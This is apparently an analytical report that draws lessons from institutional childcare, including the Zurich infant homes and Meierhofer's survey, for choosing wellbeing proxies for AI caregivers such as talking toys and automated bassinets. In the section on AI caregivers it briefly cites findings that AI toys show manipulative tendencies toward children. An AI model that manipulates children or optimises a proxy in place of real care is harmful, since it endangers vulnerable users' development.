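# What institutional childcare failures teach about specifying wellbeing objectives for AI caregivers

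## Background: institutional care, AI caregivers and proxy measures

In institutional childcare, paid staff rather than a family raise children in groups, in places such as orphanages and infant homes. During the twentieth century, some of these institutions fed, washed and medically treated infants well but gave them little attentive human contact, and the children fell behind in their development. Companies now sell AI systems that do part of a caregiver's work, including toys that hold conversations, companion chatbots and cots that rock crying babies. Their designers must decide what each system is for and how to check whether it succeeds. The people who ran the institutions faced the same task, and researchers have documented the results over decades. Those results bear on what happens to the unchecked parts of care when people judge a caregiver by the parts they can check.

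The comparison between institutional care and AI caregivers is loose. A child with a talking toy normally has parents as well, and nobody has yet left an infant in a machine's care for years.

### What an institution is

In this report, an institution is a residential facility where paid staff raise children in groups. *Institutionalisation and deinstitutionalisation of children 1* (van IJzendoorn, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, 2020), a review for a *Lancet* commission, includes orphanages, infant homes, group homes and children's villages, but excludes forensic and therapeutic units. The word "orphanage" is misleading for most of these places, since 80–90% of the children in them have a living parent. The review cites an estimate of 5.09 to 6.10 million children in institutions worldwide in 2015. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues treat this estimate with caution because countries share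 no standard definition and many institutions never register with the authorities.

In *Children in Institutional Care*, van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues combine many accounts into a composite description of life in an institution. A ward typically holds 9 to 16 children, and each caregiver on duty looks after between 8 and 31 children. Staff work long shifts, take long holidays, move between groups and quit, so a child may meet 50 to 100 caregivers in the first 19 months of life. Caregivers' training deals more with health than with how to interact with a child, and they spend most of their hours feeding, changing, bathing, cleaning and preparing food.

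Institutions differ a good deal in how bad they are. Megan Gunnar, a developmental psychologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed in 2001 to sort them into three levels by what they fail to provide:

| Gunnar's level | Food, hygiene and health care | Stimulation | Stable, long-term relationships with caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking |
| 2 | Adequate | Lacking | Lacking |
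| 3 | Adequate | Adequate | Lacking |

This is a rough sorting rather than a measured scale, because few researchers had assessed institutions systematically and Gunnar worked largely from brief descriptions by visitors. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues add that a fourth level is logically possible, in which the institution provides stable caregivers and the child misses only ordinary family life. They suggest that some SOS Children's Villages may come close. In these villages, six to eight children share a house with the same caregiver around the clock, which is very expensive.

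The Metera Babies Center in Athens, a home for about 100 infants, fits level 2. Food and health care there were adequate. Newborns lay alone in small rooms, with one caregiver for up to seven of them, and the caregivers only fed and cleaned them. At about five months the babies moved to pavilions, each with 12 children and 12 caregivers. Because the caregivers worked 24-hour shifts, whoever was on duty looked after four to six infants, and more at weekends. The official timetable had infants spending 17.5 hours a day in bed and 3.5 hours playing, which left three hours for feeding and cleaning. The wards had books and toys for the older babies, but the staff did not have time to use them with the children.

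### Physical neglect and psychosocial deprivation

Level 2 institutions are the informative ones because they separate two kinds of neglect that usually occur together. Physical neglect is a lack of food, warmth, hygiene or medical care. Psychosocial deprivation is a lack of stimulation (things to look at, handle, listen to and do) and of relational care, meaning attentive, responsive contact with a familiar caregiver who stays in the child's life.

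Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, use the term psychosocial deprivation for what children in institutions undergo, and treat it as a lack of experiences that the developing brain needs at particular periods. *Differential Associations of Deprivation and Threat With Cognitive Control and Fear Conditioning* similarly defines deprivation as the absence, or lack of complexity, of expected cognitive and social inputs in early childhood. Expected inputs are those an infant can normally count on, such as someone talking to it, picking it up and answering its cries. Because deprivation is an absence of such experiences, it is harder to notice than a bruise or a fever.

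Deprivation comes in degrees. *Differential Associations* puts institutions at the extreme end of a scale that also includes, at a less severe point, homes where a child hears less language and has less to explore. A child who spends an hour a day with an AI toy is nowhere near the extreme end.

Physical and psychosocial neglect are hard to separate in most institutions. If a child in a level 1 institution is small and slow to talk, hunger and infection might account for much of it. Hunger is a poor explanation in a place like Metera, but some of the infants' difficulties may have started before they arrived, since most came from settings with a high risk of neglect or abuse. Deprivation was also mainly psychosocial in the infant homes of 1950s Zurich, whose former residents were traced by researchers some sixty years later for *The LifeStories project*.

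Children can experience psychosocial deprivation even when staff are kind, for example when one caregiver looks after six babies on a feeding schedule. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues call the general condition "structural neglect", which covers scarce resources, unstable staffing and inadequate contact between caregivers and children.

### Developmental quotient and effect size

Two numbers turn up throughout the research on these children, and both are easy to misread.

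The developmental quotient, or DQ, is roughly the infant equivalent of IQ. An examiner gives the child a series of tasks, such as sitting up, stacking blocks or responding to words, and works out the age at which a typical child performs that well. The DQ is that developmental age divided by the child's actual age, times 100. A 12-month-old who performs like a typical 9-month-old has a DQ of 9 ÷ 12 × 100 = 75.

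Because the DQ is a ratio, it can stay the same while a child falls further behind. If the same child still has a DQ of 75 at 24 months, the child performs like an 18-month-old, and the lag has grown from three months to six. The DQ can also fall without the child losing any skills. If the child has the abilities of a 16-month-old at 24 months, the DQ falls to 67, even though the child has made slow progress over the year.

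Effect size expresses the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers write it as *d*, or as *g* when they have corrected it for small samples. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, and one group averages 100 while another averages 94. The 6-point difference gives an effect size of 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. This conversion lets researchers compare results from tests that use different scales.

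A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that van IJzendoorn and colleagues report compared children in institutions with children in families, using 75 studies of more than 3,800 children in 19 countries. The average IQ or DQ was 84 in the institutions and 104 in the comparison families. The combined effect size was about 0.75, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average child in an institution scored lower than about 77% of the children in families.

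A gap of 20 points, at a standard deviation of 15, would be an effect size of about 1.3, which does not match the pooled effect size. The two figures probably differ because the averages come only from the samples that reported absolute scores, while the pooled effect size uses each study's own spread of scores and weights the studies differently. The gap is large by either measure, but neither figure can be reliably calculated from the other.

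### AI caregivers in late 2026

An AI caregiver is an AI system given part of the work of looking after, comforting or keeping company with a dependent person. The term covers products that have little in common technically, including some that their makers would never call caregivers.

The most obvious case is talking toys, which are chatbots inside a stuffed animal or a small robot. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) describes three that the American nonprofit Common Sense Media tested: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a robot. Such toys can remember earlier conversations, ask about the child's day and say they love the child.

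How many families have an AI toy depends heavily on what counts as one. *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026) provides the most useful figure. It reports a December 2025 survey of 1,004 American parents of children aged 0 to 8, who were told not to count general voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Fifteen percent had bought an AI toy or device for their child, including 12% of parents of children under 5 and 19% of parents of children aged 5 to 8. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), a survey by BSI, the British national standards body, found that half of British children have had an AI toy or learning device bought for them. But that survey covered children up to 16 and gave tablets as an example of a device, so it is weak evidence about talking toys in particular.

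In September 2026, California banned the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a "companion chatbot". The ban lasts until January 1, 2031. *SB 867* (2026), as published by GovBuddy, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, as well as voice assistants that sustain no relationship and are unlikely to stir emotion in the user.

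Companion chatbots also come as apps, and young people use general-purpose chatbots for the same purpose. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% use AI. More than a third of those users, or about three in ten of all the children surveyed, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, asked a narrower question and found that 11% of those aged 8 to 17 said they had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The two results are compatible, because a child may ask a chatbot about a quarrel at school without thinking of it as a friend.

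Automated infant soothers work without conversation. The best known is the SNOO, a motorised bassinet. According to AASM's *SNOO Smart Sleeper granted FDA De Novo approval*, it detects a baby's cries and responds with gradually increasing white noise and motion. Consumer Reports lists the Cradlewise and the Maxi-Cosi Starling as bassinets that do much the same. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the SNOO in 2023 for keeping sleeping babies on their backs with its swaddle, not for soothing them. Whether a bassinet counts as AI is debatable, but these devices are included here because responding to a crying infant is a central part of caregiving.

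Some companion devices are also made for older people. ElliQ, a tabletop device that starts conversations and gives reminders, is aimed at people who live alone, and some dementia units use Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch. Evidence about infants applies less directly to these products because older people already had their first social experiences long ago.

All of these products leave most of the work to people. Parents and nurses still feed, wash, dress, lift and carry children, and decide when to call a doctor. Even the soother's maker recommends tending to a baby who is still crying one minute after the rocking starts, according to SafeWise's *Smart Baby Gadgets for New Parents*. The staff at Metera also did the physical work, but the infants lacked company. In a home with a talking toy, the product takes over some of the company, and how much depends on the adults. In the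 BSI survey, 54% of parents said they were likely to let their child play with an AI toy unsupervised, slightly more than would let the child play unsupervised on the street.

Research on how generative AI toys affect young children has barely started, whereas psychologists have been studying children in institutions since the 1930s. In March 2026, Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre at Cambridge published research that CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) describes as the first systematic study of generative AI toys and the development of children under five.

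### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

A wellbeing objective states what a caregiver, human or AI, should achieve for the person in its care. One example is that a child should grow up healthy, secure and able to get on with other people. Nobody can measure this directly, and much of it will not show for years, so people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the wellbeing they want. A baby's weight is a reasonable proxy, though a limited one. Weighing takes a minute, and a baby who gains weight steadily is usually in better health than one who does not.

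A proxy tends to become less reliable when it becomes a target. For example, a telephone helpline manager wants callers to get their problems solved but cannot listen to every call. The manager notices that the best staff have the shortest calls, because they know the answers, and so pays a bonus to anyone who averages under five minutes. Some staff learn the answers faster, but others transfer difficult callers to another department or let the line drop. Average call length falls but fewer callers get help, because the bonus rewards staff for ending calls quickly whether or not they solve the problem.

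Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Some proxies do remain reliable as targets, particularly when the easiest way to improve the number is to do the job properly.

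A proxy can also mislead when nobody is trying to improve it. Metera's pavilions had 12 caregivers for 12 infants, so an official could have accurately recorded "one caregiver per child". But that ratio did not measure how many adults were in the room at a given time, or whether any of them was talking to a baby. The helpline's measure worked until people began to chase it, whereas the staffing ratio at Metera missed what mattered from the start, so the two failures need different remedies.

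The choice of proxy matters more for an AI caregiver than for a human one, because developers train AI systems on measurable signals, such as users' ratings of their answers. A night nurse whose supervisor checks only the feeding chart may still pick up a crying baby out of affection or habit. An AI system has that kind of tendency only if something in its training produced it.

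## How infant institutions came to judge care by feeding, hygiene and survival

Doctors who ran infant institutions around 1900 judged them mainly by how many babies died. This was a sensible proxy at the time, because a great many babies died and better feeding and hygiene could save them. These doctors and their successors then built the wards' daily routine around infection control, and they kept both the routine and the measure long after most babies were surviving.

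### Why doctors counted deaths

Van IJzendoorn and colleagues put mortality in children's institutions at 50–70% into the early twentieth century, and attribute it partly to dirty conditions and poor food. Santa Maria degl'Innocenti, one of the first large infant homes, dates from 1445 and was meant to address child abandonment. It housed about 1,000 children by 1484.

An institution that loses half its children must first keep more of them alive, and deaths are easy to measure. Anyone can recognise a death, and a register of admissions and burials is enough to work out the rate. Nineteenth-century physicians could therefore compare death rates inside and outside institutions long before anyone could test a baby's development. *The Care of Abandoned Children* (1870) summarises statistics that the New York physician Abraham Jacobi collected from eleven European countries. About 21% of all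 infants died in their first year, counting stillbirths, and the figure for foundling homes was commonly double that. Children under two died at more than twice the outside rate even in the most carefully run institutions.

*Infant Feeding, and Its Influence on Life*, a nineteenth-century work on the causes of infant death, reports that over five years 72.2% of 52,883 foundlings in town hospitals died, compared with 11.5% of 122,110 foundlings in the country. The contrast probably exaggerates the danger of the town hospitals, because the risk of death was highest in the first month of life and a baby who reached the country had probably already survived part of that month.

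Death rates also gave quick feedback. A doctor who changed the milk supply could see within a year or so whether fewer babies were dying. No similar measure of a baby's mental development existed until the 1920s. The psychologists Hildegard Hetzer and Käthe Wolf in Vienna published their tests for the first year of life in 1928.

### From infection control to isolation

Rowold (2018), in *What Do Babies Need to Thrive?*, traces the word "hospitalism" through half a century of medical argument. In 1897 the American editor Floyd Crandall used it for the excessive death rate among hospital patients under a year old. Writing in the same journal that year, Henry Chapin drew on twelve years of hospital work to describe the condition. According to Frye, in *Pediatrics* (1897), Chapin saw infants lose weight steadily for reasons unrelated to their original illness, even when they seemed to be digesting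 suitable food. He advised keeping babies out of hospital if possible, and otherwise sending them home within two weeks.

Paediatricians in Germany, which was becoming the centre of the field, thought they could make the institutions safe instead. In Berlin, Otto Heubner and Heinrich Finkelstein were influenced by Robert Koch's discoveries about bacteria. They concluded that nurses and feeding equipment were carrying infections from one baby to the next, and that strict hygiene would prevent this. Arthur Schlossmann, who ran infant hospitals in Dresden and then Düsseldorf, agreed about the germs but insisted that sick babies also needed human milk, so he employed wet nurses on site.

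When Schlossmann arrived in Düsseldorf in 1906, the local orphanage had an infant mortality rate of 71.5%. The infant hospital he set up there had a rate of 16.8% between 1907 and 1912. The two rates are hard to compare, because a hospital patient may stay for weeks and an orphan for months, and a shorter stay leaves less time to die there. But the hospital did take in sick foundlings, so it was not simply choosing healthy babies. In 1923 Schlossmann announced that "the problem of the institutional care of infants has been solved".

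If infection was the only danger, each step from there to isolation was reasonable. Schlossmann treated every child as potentially infectious on any part of its body. If any pair of hands may carry a germ, a baby is safer when fewer hands touch it. Visitors bring germs in from outside, so Schlossmann ideally wanted relatives to come once a week and look through a glass window. Nurses who must scrub before and after handling each baby will pick babies up only when they have to.

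In 1942 Harry Bakwin, chief paediatrician at Bellevue Hospital in New York, described hospitals where small cubicles had replaced the open wards and masked and hooded staff moved carefully to avoid stirring up bacteria. The hospitals shut parents out, and nurses handled the infants as little as possible. Each measure reduced the infants' contact with adults, and a doctor who looked only at deaths and infections had no way of seeing that as a harm.

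Isolation may not even have been the best way to keep babies alive. On Bakwin's ward, parents could visit freely and nurses were instructed to cuddle the babies whenever they could. Bakwin reported that mortality fell, despite the greater chance of cross-infection. This was a before-and-after comparison in a period when medical treatment was improving, so it is weak evidence that cuddling saved lives. But it suggests that the extra contact was less dangerous than doctors had feared.

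Fixed feeding times and the fear of spoiling came from a wider set of ideas about upbringing. Lannen, Sticca and colleagues (2025), in *Säuglingsheimplatzierungen unter Bedingungen psychosozialer Deprivation und ihre Bedeutung über die Lebensspanne*, describe discipline, order and little bodily contact as central principles of the nineteenth-century hygiene movement, which did much to reduce infant mortality. Many people also believed that children needed a strict upbringing to become useful members of society. Staff in children's homes and hospitals applied the rules especially strictly. A timetable also suits a ward where a few nurses feed many babies, and a supervisor can easily check that they follow it.

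The fear of spoiling babies made leaving them alone seem good for them. A nurse who worried only about infection might still pick up a crying baby if the baby was healthy and the nurse's hands were clean, but a nurse who also worried about spoiling the baby would think it kinder to walk past. An institution that shared both worries had no reason to spend spare time keeping babies company.

### What the quiet ward meant

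Feeding, hygiene and survival looked like a complete standard of care to the many doctors who thought babies needed nothing else. According to Rowold, the prevailing medical view at the turn of the century was that young babies could feel pleasure and displeasure but could not yet make sense of their surroundings or depend emotionally on anyone. On this view, trained nurses could replace a mother, except for her milk.

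According to Lannen and colleagues, people in Switzerland still regarded the infant as a simple, reflex-driven being until the late 1960s. *Development and Health of Adults Formerly Placed in Infant Care Institutions* (Lannen, Sand and colleagues, 2021) adds that people commonly believed being looked after by strangers did infants no harm. If infants ran on reflexes, they would need the right inputs at the right times, and it would make no difference who provided them.

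This belief did more damage than the choice of measure. A doctor who counts deaths because nothing else can be counted may still suspect that babies need other things. But a doctor who thinks there is nothing else to count has made the proxy the whole wellbeing objective, and will interpret any new observation in terms of deaths.

In 1906 Schlossmann wrote that visitors to his hospital always noticed how little the children cried, and that one could often spend more than an hour in a room with fifteen of them without hearing a sound. He took this silence as a sign of contentment, reasoning that a baby with no physical discomfort had nothing to cry about.

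Meinhard von Pfaundler, who had edited a textbook with Schlossmann, came to the opposite conclusion within a few years. He thought the babies were quiet because they had learned that crying achieved nothing, and that they had stopped responding to much of what happened around them. He had been criticising the standard advice since the 1890s, including feeding by the clock, ignoring crying, and the ban on carrying and rocking. He believed babies developed through the stimulation of a close relationship with their mothers, and that nurses caring for many babies at once could not provide it.

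Both men were looking at the same silent room, and mortality figures could not show which of them was right. Pfaundler's colleagues largely ignored him. By the mid-1920s he had also made his own argument less clear by claiming that institutional babies probably came from inferior stock.

Defenders of isolation also held critics to a standard of proof that isolation itself had never met. In 1944 a reader of the *British Medical Journal* attacked the design of a new babies' ward in Birmingham, which would keep infants in what the reader called "glass cages". A doctor at the hospital replied that the critic had offered no "shred of evidence" about the effects on the babies' mental health. Another correspondent called loneliness a minor problem compared with infection, and said that most babies on such wards were "not yet at a sociable age".

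In 1933–34 the psychologists Hildegard Durfee and Käthe Wolf published test results from several institutions for infants under one. Institutions that followed strict paediatric principles had particular problems, and babies did best where mothers were present. But the research appeared in a German journal, and hospitals collected infection and death rates but no comparable test results.

### Who checked the homes

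An institution's own records tend to have the same gap. Lannen, Graf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ripples across generations* that routine records capture physical care, medical events and placements more readily than how often or how well a caregiver responds to a child.

In the 1970s, Zurich's municipal infant homes came under the city's youth office, and a lay commission advised the city on them. *«Migrantin, Arbeiterin und Mutter»* (Hörler, 2024), a study of these homes, draws on their annual reports, in which each home's own doctor covered the children's health and the running of the home. Although a doctor can notice more than illness, a yearly health report is a poor source for learning whether anyone talked to the babies.

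Funding did not lead the homes to judge care more broadly. Barras, Jungo and Sager (2024), in *Diffuse Verantwortlichkeiten*, a volume on the Swiss welfare system, write that funders did not effectively tie their payments to quality requirements. The authorities also depended on private homes for places, which gave them a reason not to inspect too strictly. This applies to Swiss residential homes in general, of which infant homes were only a small part.

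Zurich was not unusual in still having such homes. *This house is not a home* (Berth, 2021) found that infant homes in both German states reached their peak capacity in the early 1960s, when one in forty East German children under three lived in one, about twice the West German rate.

### Marie Meierhofer's survey, 1958 to 1961

Marie Meierhofer, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist, was a city doctor in Zurich from 1948 to 1952. In 1957 she founded an institute for children's mental health, and the next year she began surveying all 12 infant and toddler homes in the canton.

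The children were in the homes mostly for social and legal reasons. Hörler reports that in 1960 the homes gave birth outside marriage as the reason for more than half of the placements, and the mother's work for about 40%. The authorities regarded young unmarried mothers as slovenly and in need of discipline. Migrant workers, most of them Italian, could stay in the country only if they worked full time, and there was no paid maternity leave. Many babies therefore entered a home within two weeks of birth. Few were there because of a disability or maltreatment that might itself have slowed their development, which makes the survey more informative.

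Meierhofer's team collected data for 16 months, during which about 630 children lived in the homes. The team examined children who were at least three months old, had entered a home by the age of six months and had spent no more than three months away since. It left out those who had a diagnosed medical disorder or an acute infection, or who became distressed when the examiner tried to test them, so the survey missed some of the sickest and most upset children. The survey covered every home but only about 430 children, roughly two-thirds of the total, although later accounts sometimes describe it as covering every child in the homes.

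The team gave each child a standard developmental test, measured height and weight, and looked up the family background in guardianship files and staff information. They also observed, photographed and filmed the children during the daily routine. For each home they recorded the number of children per caregiver, the staff's training and the time caregivers spent with each child. As far as the surviving records show, nobody had asked the homes for that last figure before, and measuring it required an observer on the ward.

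The homes did well by the usual standard. *Raised in conditions of psychosocial deprivation* (Sand, Sticca and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the original records, describes frequent ward rounds by doctors in every home. All the children received medical care and vaccinations. The staff bathed them daily and kept to strict feeding schedules, and Meierhofer's team judged the food, hygiene and medical care adequate.

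The same team found that caregivers spent an average of about 56 minutes a day with each child, including feeding, changing and bathing. Even in the better homes it was typically under an hour and a half. Babies who could not yet move about stayed in their cribs all day except when a nurse was attending to them. Staff separated children with infections from the group and largely left them alone. In some homes a nurse held the baby during a feed, while in others the nurse put the bottle in the bed and moved on. A feeding chart would not show this difference, because both babies got their milk on time.

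Meierhofer compared the children in the homes with children growing up in Zurich families in the same years, whom researchers at the University Children's Hospital were following for another study. Those in the homes were behind in every area, especially language. She and Wilhelm Keller published the results in a German-language book, *Frustration im frühen Kindesalter*, which first appeared in 1966 and is now out of print.

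### The 2024 reanalysis

The study was careful, but its original analysis was basic. It looked at two variables at a time, ignored missing data and often compared only particular subgroups. Sand and colleagues retrieved the mostly handwritten sheets, entered them into a computer and reanalysed the data. They kept the 332 children, aged 3 to 29 months, who had taken the same test as the family group, and paired each one with a family-raised child of the same sex and nearly the same age. The average age was about 11 months in both groups.

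| Area of development | Average DQ, children in the homes | Average DQ, children in families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.8 | 100.5 | 15.7 |
| Gross motor (sitting, crawling, walking) | 89.9 | 100.8 | 10.9 |
| Fine motor (grasping, handling) | 88.1 | 98.8 | 10.7 |
| Social | 83.3 | 102.1 | 18.8 |
| Language | 65.2 | 101.5 | 36.3 |

An 11-month-old with a language DQ of 65 understands and babbles like a child of about seven months. The same child would be only about a month behind in using its hands.

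The overall gap corresponds to an effect size of 1.60, which would put the average child in the homes below about 95% of the children in families. That is twice the pooled effect size of about 0.75 from the international meta-analysis in the previous section, although the gap in points is smaller here (15.7 against 20). The effect size is larger because scores in Zurich varied less, with standard deviations of 11 in the homes and 8.5 in the families. At the more common standard deviation of 15, the same gap would give an effect size of about 1.05. The 1.60 is therefore not evidence that the Zurich homes were twice as harmful as the average institution.

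The published effect size for language, 1.21, also looks wrong. The averages and standard deviations in the same table give about 1.7, and the effect sizes for the other three separate areas are similarly too low. Sand and colleagues do not explain the difference. Language shows the largest gap by either calculation.

Factors other than the homes seem unlikely to explain the children's whole delay. Their average birth weight was 3,286 grams, against 3,334 in the family group, so they do not seem to have been less healthy at birth. They entered a home at 16 days old on average, which left little time for family life to harm them. All the comparison children were Swiss and only 45% of the children in the homes were, but the gap remained when Sand and colleagues adjusted for nationality. The researchers had very little information about the parents' income or education and could not adjust for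 either, so these may explain some of the gap. Still, family background seems unlikely to have produced a 36-point difference in language at 11 months.

Children who had been in the homes longer scored lower overall, and the link was strongest for language and social skills. This pattern fits a harmful environment, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because nearly all the children had arrived soon after birth, so a child who had been there for 20 months was also about 20 months old. Language tests measure real words at that age but only sounds at four months, so they may be better at detecting a delay in older children. Researchers traced the children again about sixty years later, and the University of Zurich's *Early Institutional Care Lowers Life Expectancy* (2026) reports higher mortality among them than in the family group.

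### What predicted development within the homes

Some children in the homes did much better than others, and Meierhofer had found clear differences between the 12 homes. Lannen and colleagues, in their 2021 study protocol, credit her with showing that interaction time and staffing accounted for those differences. Sand and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the protocol, say she suggested this but never tested it. They tested it themselves by putting seven possible predictors of a child's overall DQ into one model.

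| Predictor | Standardised coefficient | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Family visits at least once a week | 0.19 | Yes |
| At least every other weekend at home | 0.16 | Borderline |
| Birth weight | 0.15 | Yes |
| Interaction time in the home | 0.14 | Yes |
| Time spent in institutions | −0.16 | Yes |
| Age on entering | −0.08 | No |
| Children per caregiver | 0.01 | No |

A standardised coefficient shows how many standard deviations DQ changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. For interaction time, one standard deviation was 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes a day. A coefficient of 0.14 therefore means that 22 more minutes a day was associated with about 1.5 more DQ points (0.14 × 11). Weekly family visits were associated with roughly 4 or 5 points, if the coefficient is standardised in the usual way.

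The result for family visits is encouraging, since visits give a child individual attention from someone who keeps coming back. But the visits were not randomly assigned, so parents who came every week may have differed in other ways from parents who did not. Meierhofer's original analysis of the same children had also found no link with family contact. In the raw data, the correlation between visits and DQ is only 0.12 and borderline. The link is stronger when the model adjusts for the fact that children with weekly visits were less likely to go home at weekends and had lower birth weights.

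The number of children per caregiver, which averaged 4.3, is the figure an inspector would find easiest to check, but it did not predict DQ in the model. Its correlation with DQ was also negligible (−0.06) when no other predictors were included. The model alone could miss an effect of staffing because it holds interaction time constant, and homes with more children per caregiver had less interaction time (a correlation of −0.52). If staffing helps children by giving caregivers more time for each of them, that benefit would appear in the model as an effect of interaction time.

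A better reason for caution is that observations of staffing survive for only about half the homes. For the others, Sand and colleagues used the heads' official figures for a home at full capacity with every post filled. But staff shortages were common, homes often took in more children than they had places for, and some nurses also did the housekeeping and paperwork. So the study mostly shows that official ratios were uninformative, and it is much weaker evidence on whether more staff would have helped. An earlier meta-analysis, which Sand and colleagues cite, also did not find an effect of staffing ratios in institutions.

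Interaction time was a better predictor than the ratio, but it was still a proxy. It predicted gross motor skills (0.17), but its links with language (0.12), where the children were furthest behind, and social skills (0.04) were too weak to distinguish from zero. Sand and colleagues' explanation is that nurses in the homes with more interaction time held babies to feed them. Those babies changed position more often, which helps a child learn to sit and crawl. The measure treats twenty minutes of silent holding the same as twenty minutes of talk. Interaction time was low in all the homes, so the analysis cannot show what three or four hours a day would have done.

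Interaction time is an average for each home, not a measurement of each child, and children who had moved between homes received a weighted average. The 332 children therefore provide at most 12 independent values, and 68 of them have no value at all. Sand and colleagues corrected for children sharing a home, but such corrections are less reliable with only 12 groups. The averages also hide differences between age groups, and the youngest babies probably got the least interaction.

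Data are missing for the other predictors as well. Of the 332 records, 221 (67%) lacked at least one variable, either because nobody recorded it or because the sheet was lost in the following sixty years. Sand and colleagues filled most of the gaps by multiple imputation. They predicted each missing value several times from the child's other data, ran the analysis on every completed version and pooled the results. This method works well when the recorded data are good predictors of the missing values. The gaps were not random, because more information survived for the children whom Meierhofer studied again in adolescence.

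Together, the seven predictors explained 9% of the variation in overall DQ between children in the homes. Some of the remaining 91% is noise, because a baby who is tired on test day will score badly. Some probably comes from how particular adults treated particular children. According to the survey notes, certain caregivers had favourites, but the surviving records do not cover this for every child, so Sand and colleagues had to leave it out.

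## How a lack of relational care harms a child who is fed and clean

Meierhofer's survey found that children in clean homes with adequate food were far behind in their development, especially in language, but it could not show what caused the delay. The usual explanation starts with the interactions an infant and an adult have many times a day. Experiments support some steps in this explanation, while others are plausible inferences that nobody has tested directly.

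### What an infant learns from an adult's response

A four-month-old wakes up hungry and whimpers. In most families, an adult who knows the baby comes, says something, picks the baby up and offers milk, and the whimpering stops. After hundreds of repetitions, the baby has had a chance to learn that someone comes when it cries. It has also heard a voice reply to its sounds, which is how conversation begins, and it has calmed down with another person's help.

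If nobody comes when a baby cries, the baby may eventually cry less, which is how Pfaundler explained the silence on Schlossmann's wards. With fixed feeding times, somebody comes at the set time whether or not the baby has cried, so the baby gets its milk without learning that its signals make any difference.

A child who meets dozens of caregivers also gets inconsistent responses. One nurse takes a whimper for hunger and the next takes it for tiredness, and neither stays long enough to find out which it was. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues add that staff in a typical institution work in a business-like way, with little warmth and little response to what an individual child feels or wants to explore.

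Babies notice whether an adult is responding to them. In the still-face experiment, which the American psychologist Edward Tronick introduced in the 1970s, a mother plays with her baby and then looks at it for a couple of minutes without reacting. Babies a few months old typically try to win her back and then turn away. Researchers have repeated the experiment many times, so the effect over a few minutes is well established, but they cannot ethically extend it to months to see what happens.

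The long-term evidence is more indirect. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* followed up children from institutions in Bucharest, testing them at about age 12. It links early deprivation to a poorer ability to learn that one event goes with another, known as associative learning. We would expect this if the children had grown up where their actions rarely had consequences. But they were tested years after infancy, and other features of institutional life could have had the same effect.

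### Experience-expectant brain development

The neuroscientist William Greenough used the term "experience-expectant" for brain development that relies on experiences nearly every infant gets. The young brain forms many more connections between nerve cells than it will keep. Those it uses regularly tend to survive, and it prunes many of the others.

Vision is the clearest case of an ability that depends on early experience. A baby born with dense cataracts will see poorly for life if surgeons remove them too late, even though light can then reach the back of the eye. Learning to read, by contrast, depends on experience that only some people have, and people can do it at almost any age.

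Nearly every surviving infant has also had an adult who responds, since an infant without one would usually have died. Brain development plausibly relies on this experience too. For vision, scientists have traced the effect of missing experience to individual brain cells in animals raised with one eye closed. The evidence for social contact in humans is much less direct.

*The science of early adversity* (Berens and Nelson, 2015) suggests that excessive pruning of synapses could explain why neglected children tend to have smaller heads, though poor nutrition can have the same effect. It also describes a study of Romanian children adopted by British families before the age of two, which linked lasting deficits to institutional care beyond the age of six months. The reason may be a sensitive period, a stretch of early life in which a missing experience does the most damage. It may equally be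 the total amount of deprivation, because the children who left later had also spent longer in institutions.

The best evidence that institutions cause developmental delay comes from a trial in Bucharest that randomly assigned 68 young children to foster families and 68 to remain in institutional care. Random assignment largely rules out poverty or illness as the explanation for the delay. However, foster families differ from institutions in food, toys, outings and number of adults, as well as in how the adults respond to the child. The trial therefore shows that institutional care as a whole does harm, but not how much of the harm comes from each of these differences.

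### Stress and attachment

Infants are poor at calming themselves. An adult who picks up and rocks a crying baby does part of the calming for it, and the usual theory is that the baby's own stress system develops with this help.

Animal experiments support the theory. Bogin (2023), in *What makes people grow?*, reports that rat pups whose mothers licked them had lower levels of stress hormones, grew faster and scored better on learning tests than pups whose mothers did not. Bogin also recounts Harry Harlow's experiments with infant rhesus monkeys, which preferred clinging to a soft cloth dummy over a wire one that held a bottle, so their attachment was evidently not just a by-product of feeding. The monkeys with a cloth dummy still developed abnormally, though less severely than those with only a wire one. Softness was therefore not enough, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of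 a mother's responses, because a dummy also lacks much else that a mother provides.

The evidence from children is messier. Most of it concerns cortisol, a hormone that helps the body cope with stress and normally peaks in the morning and falls towards night. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues report a 1997 study of 46 two-year-olds in a Romanian institution. None had the normal rhythm, and their cortisol was low in the morning and slightly high in the evening.

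A later study in Ukraine compared 16 children in institutions, aged three to six, with 18 children in families, and found that cortisol fell over the day as normal in both groups. The institutional children of normal height produced more cortisol over the day than the family group, but the severely stunted ones did not. Those stunted children had suffered a lack of oxygen around birth, and their treatment had included steroids, which could have affected the result. Institutional life probably disturbs the stress system, though apparently not always in the same direction. When van IJzendoorn and colleagues wrote in 2011, there was almost no evidence on whether the hormonal changes cause children's other problems or merely accompany them.

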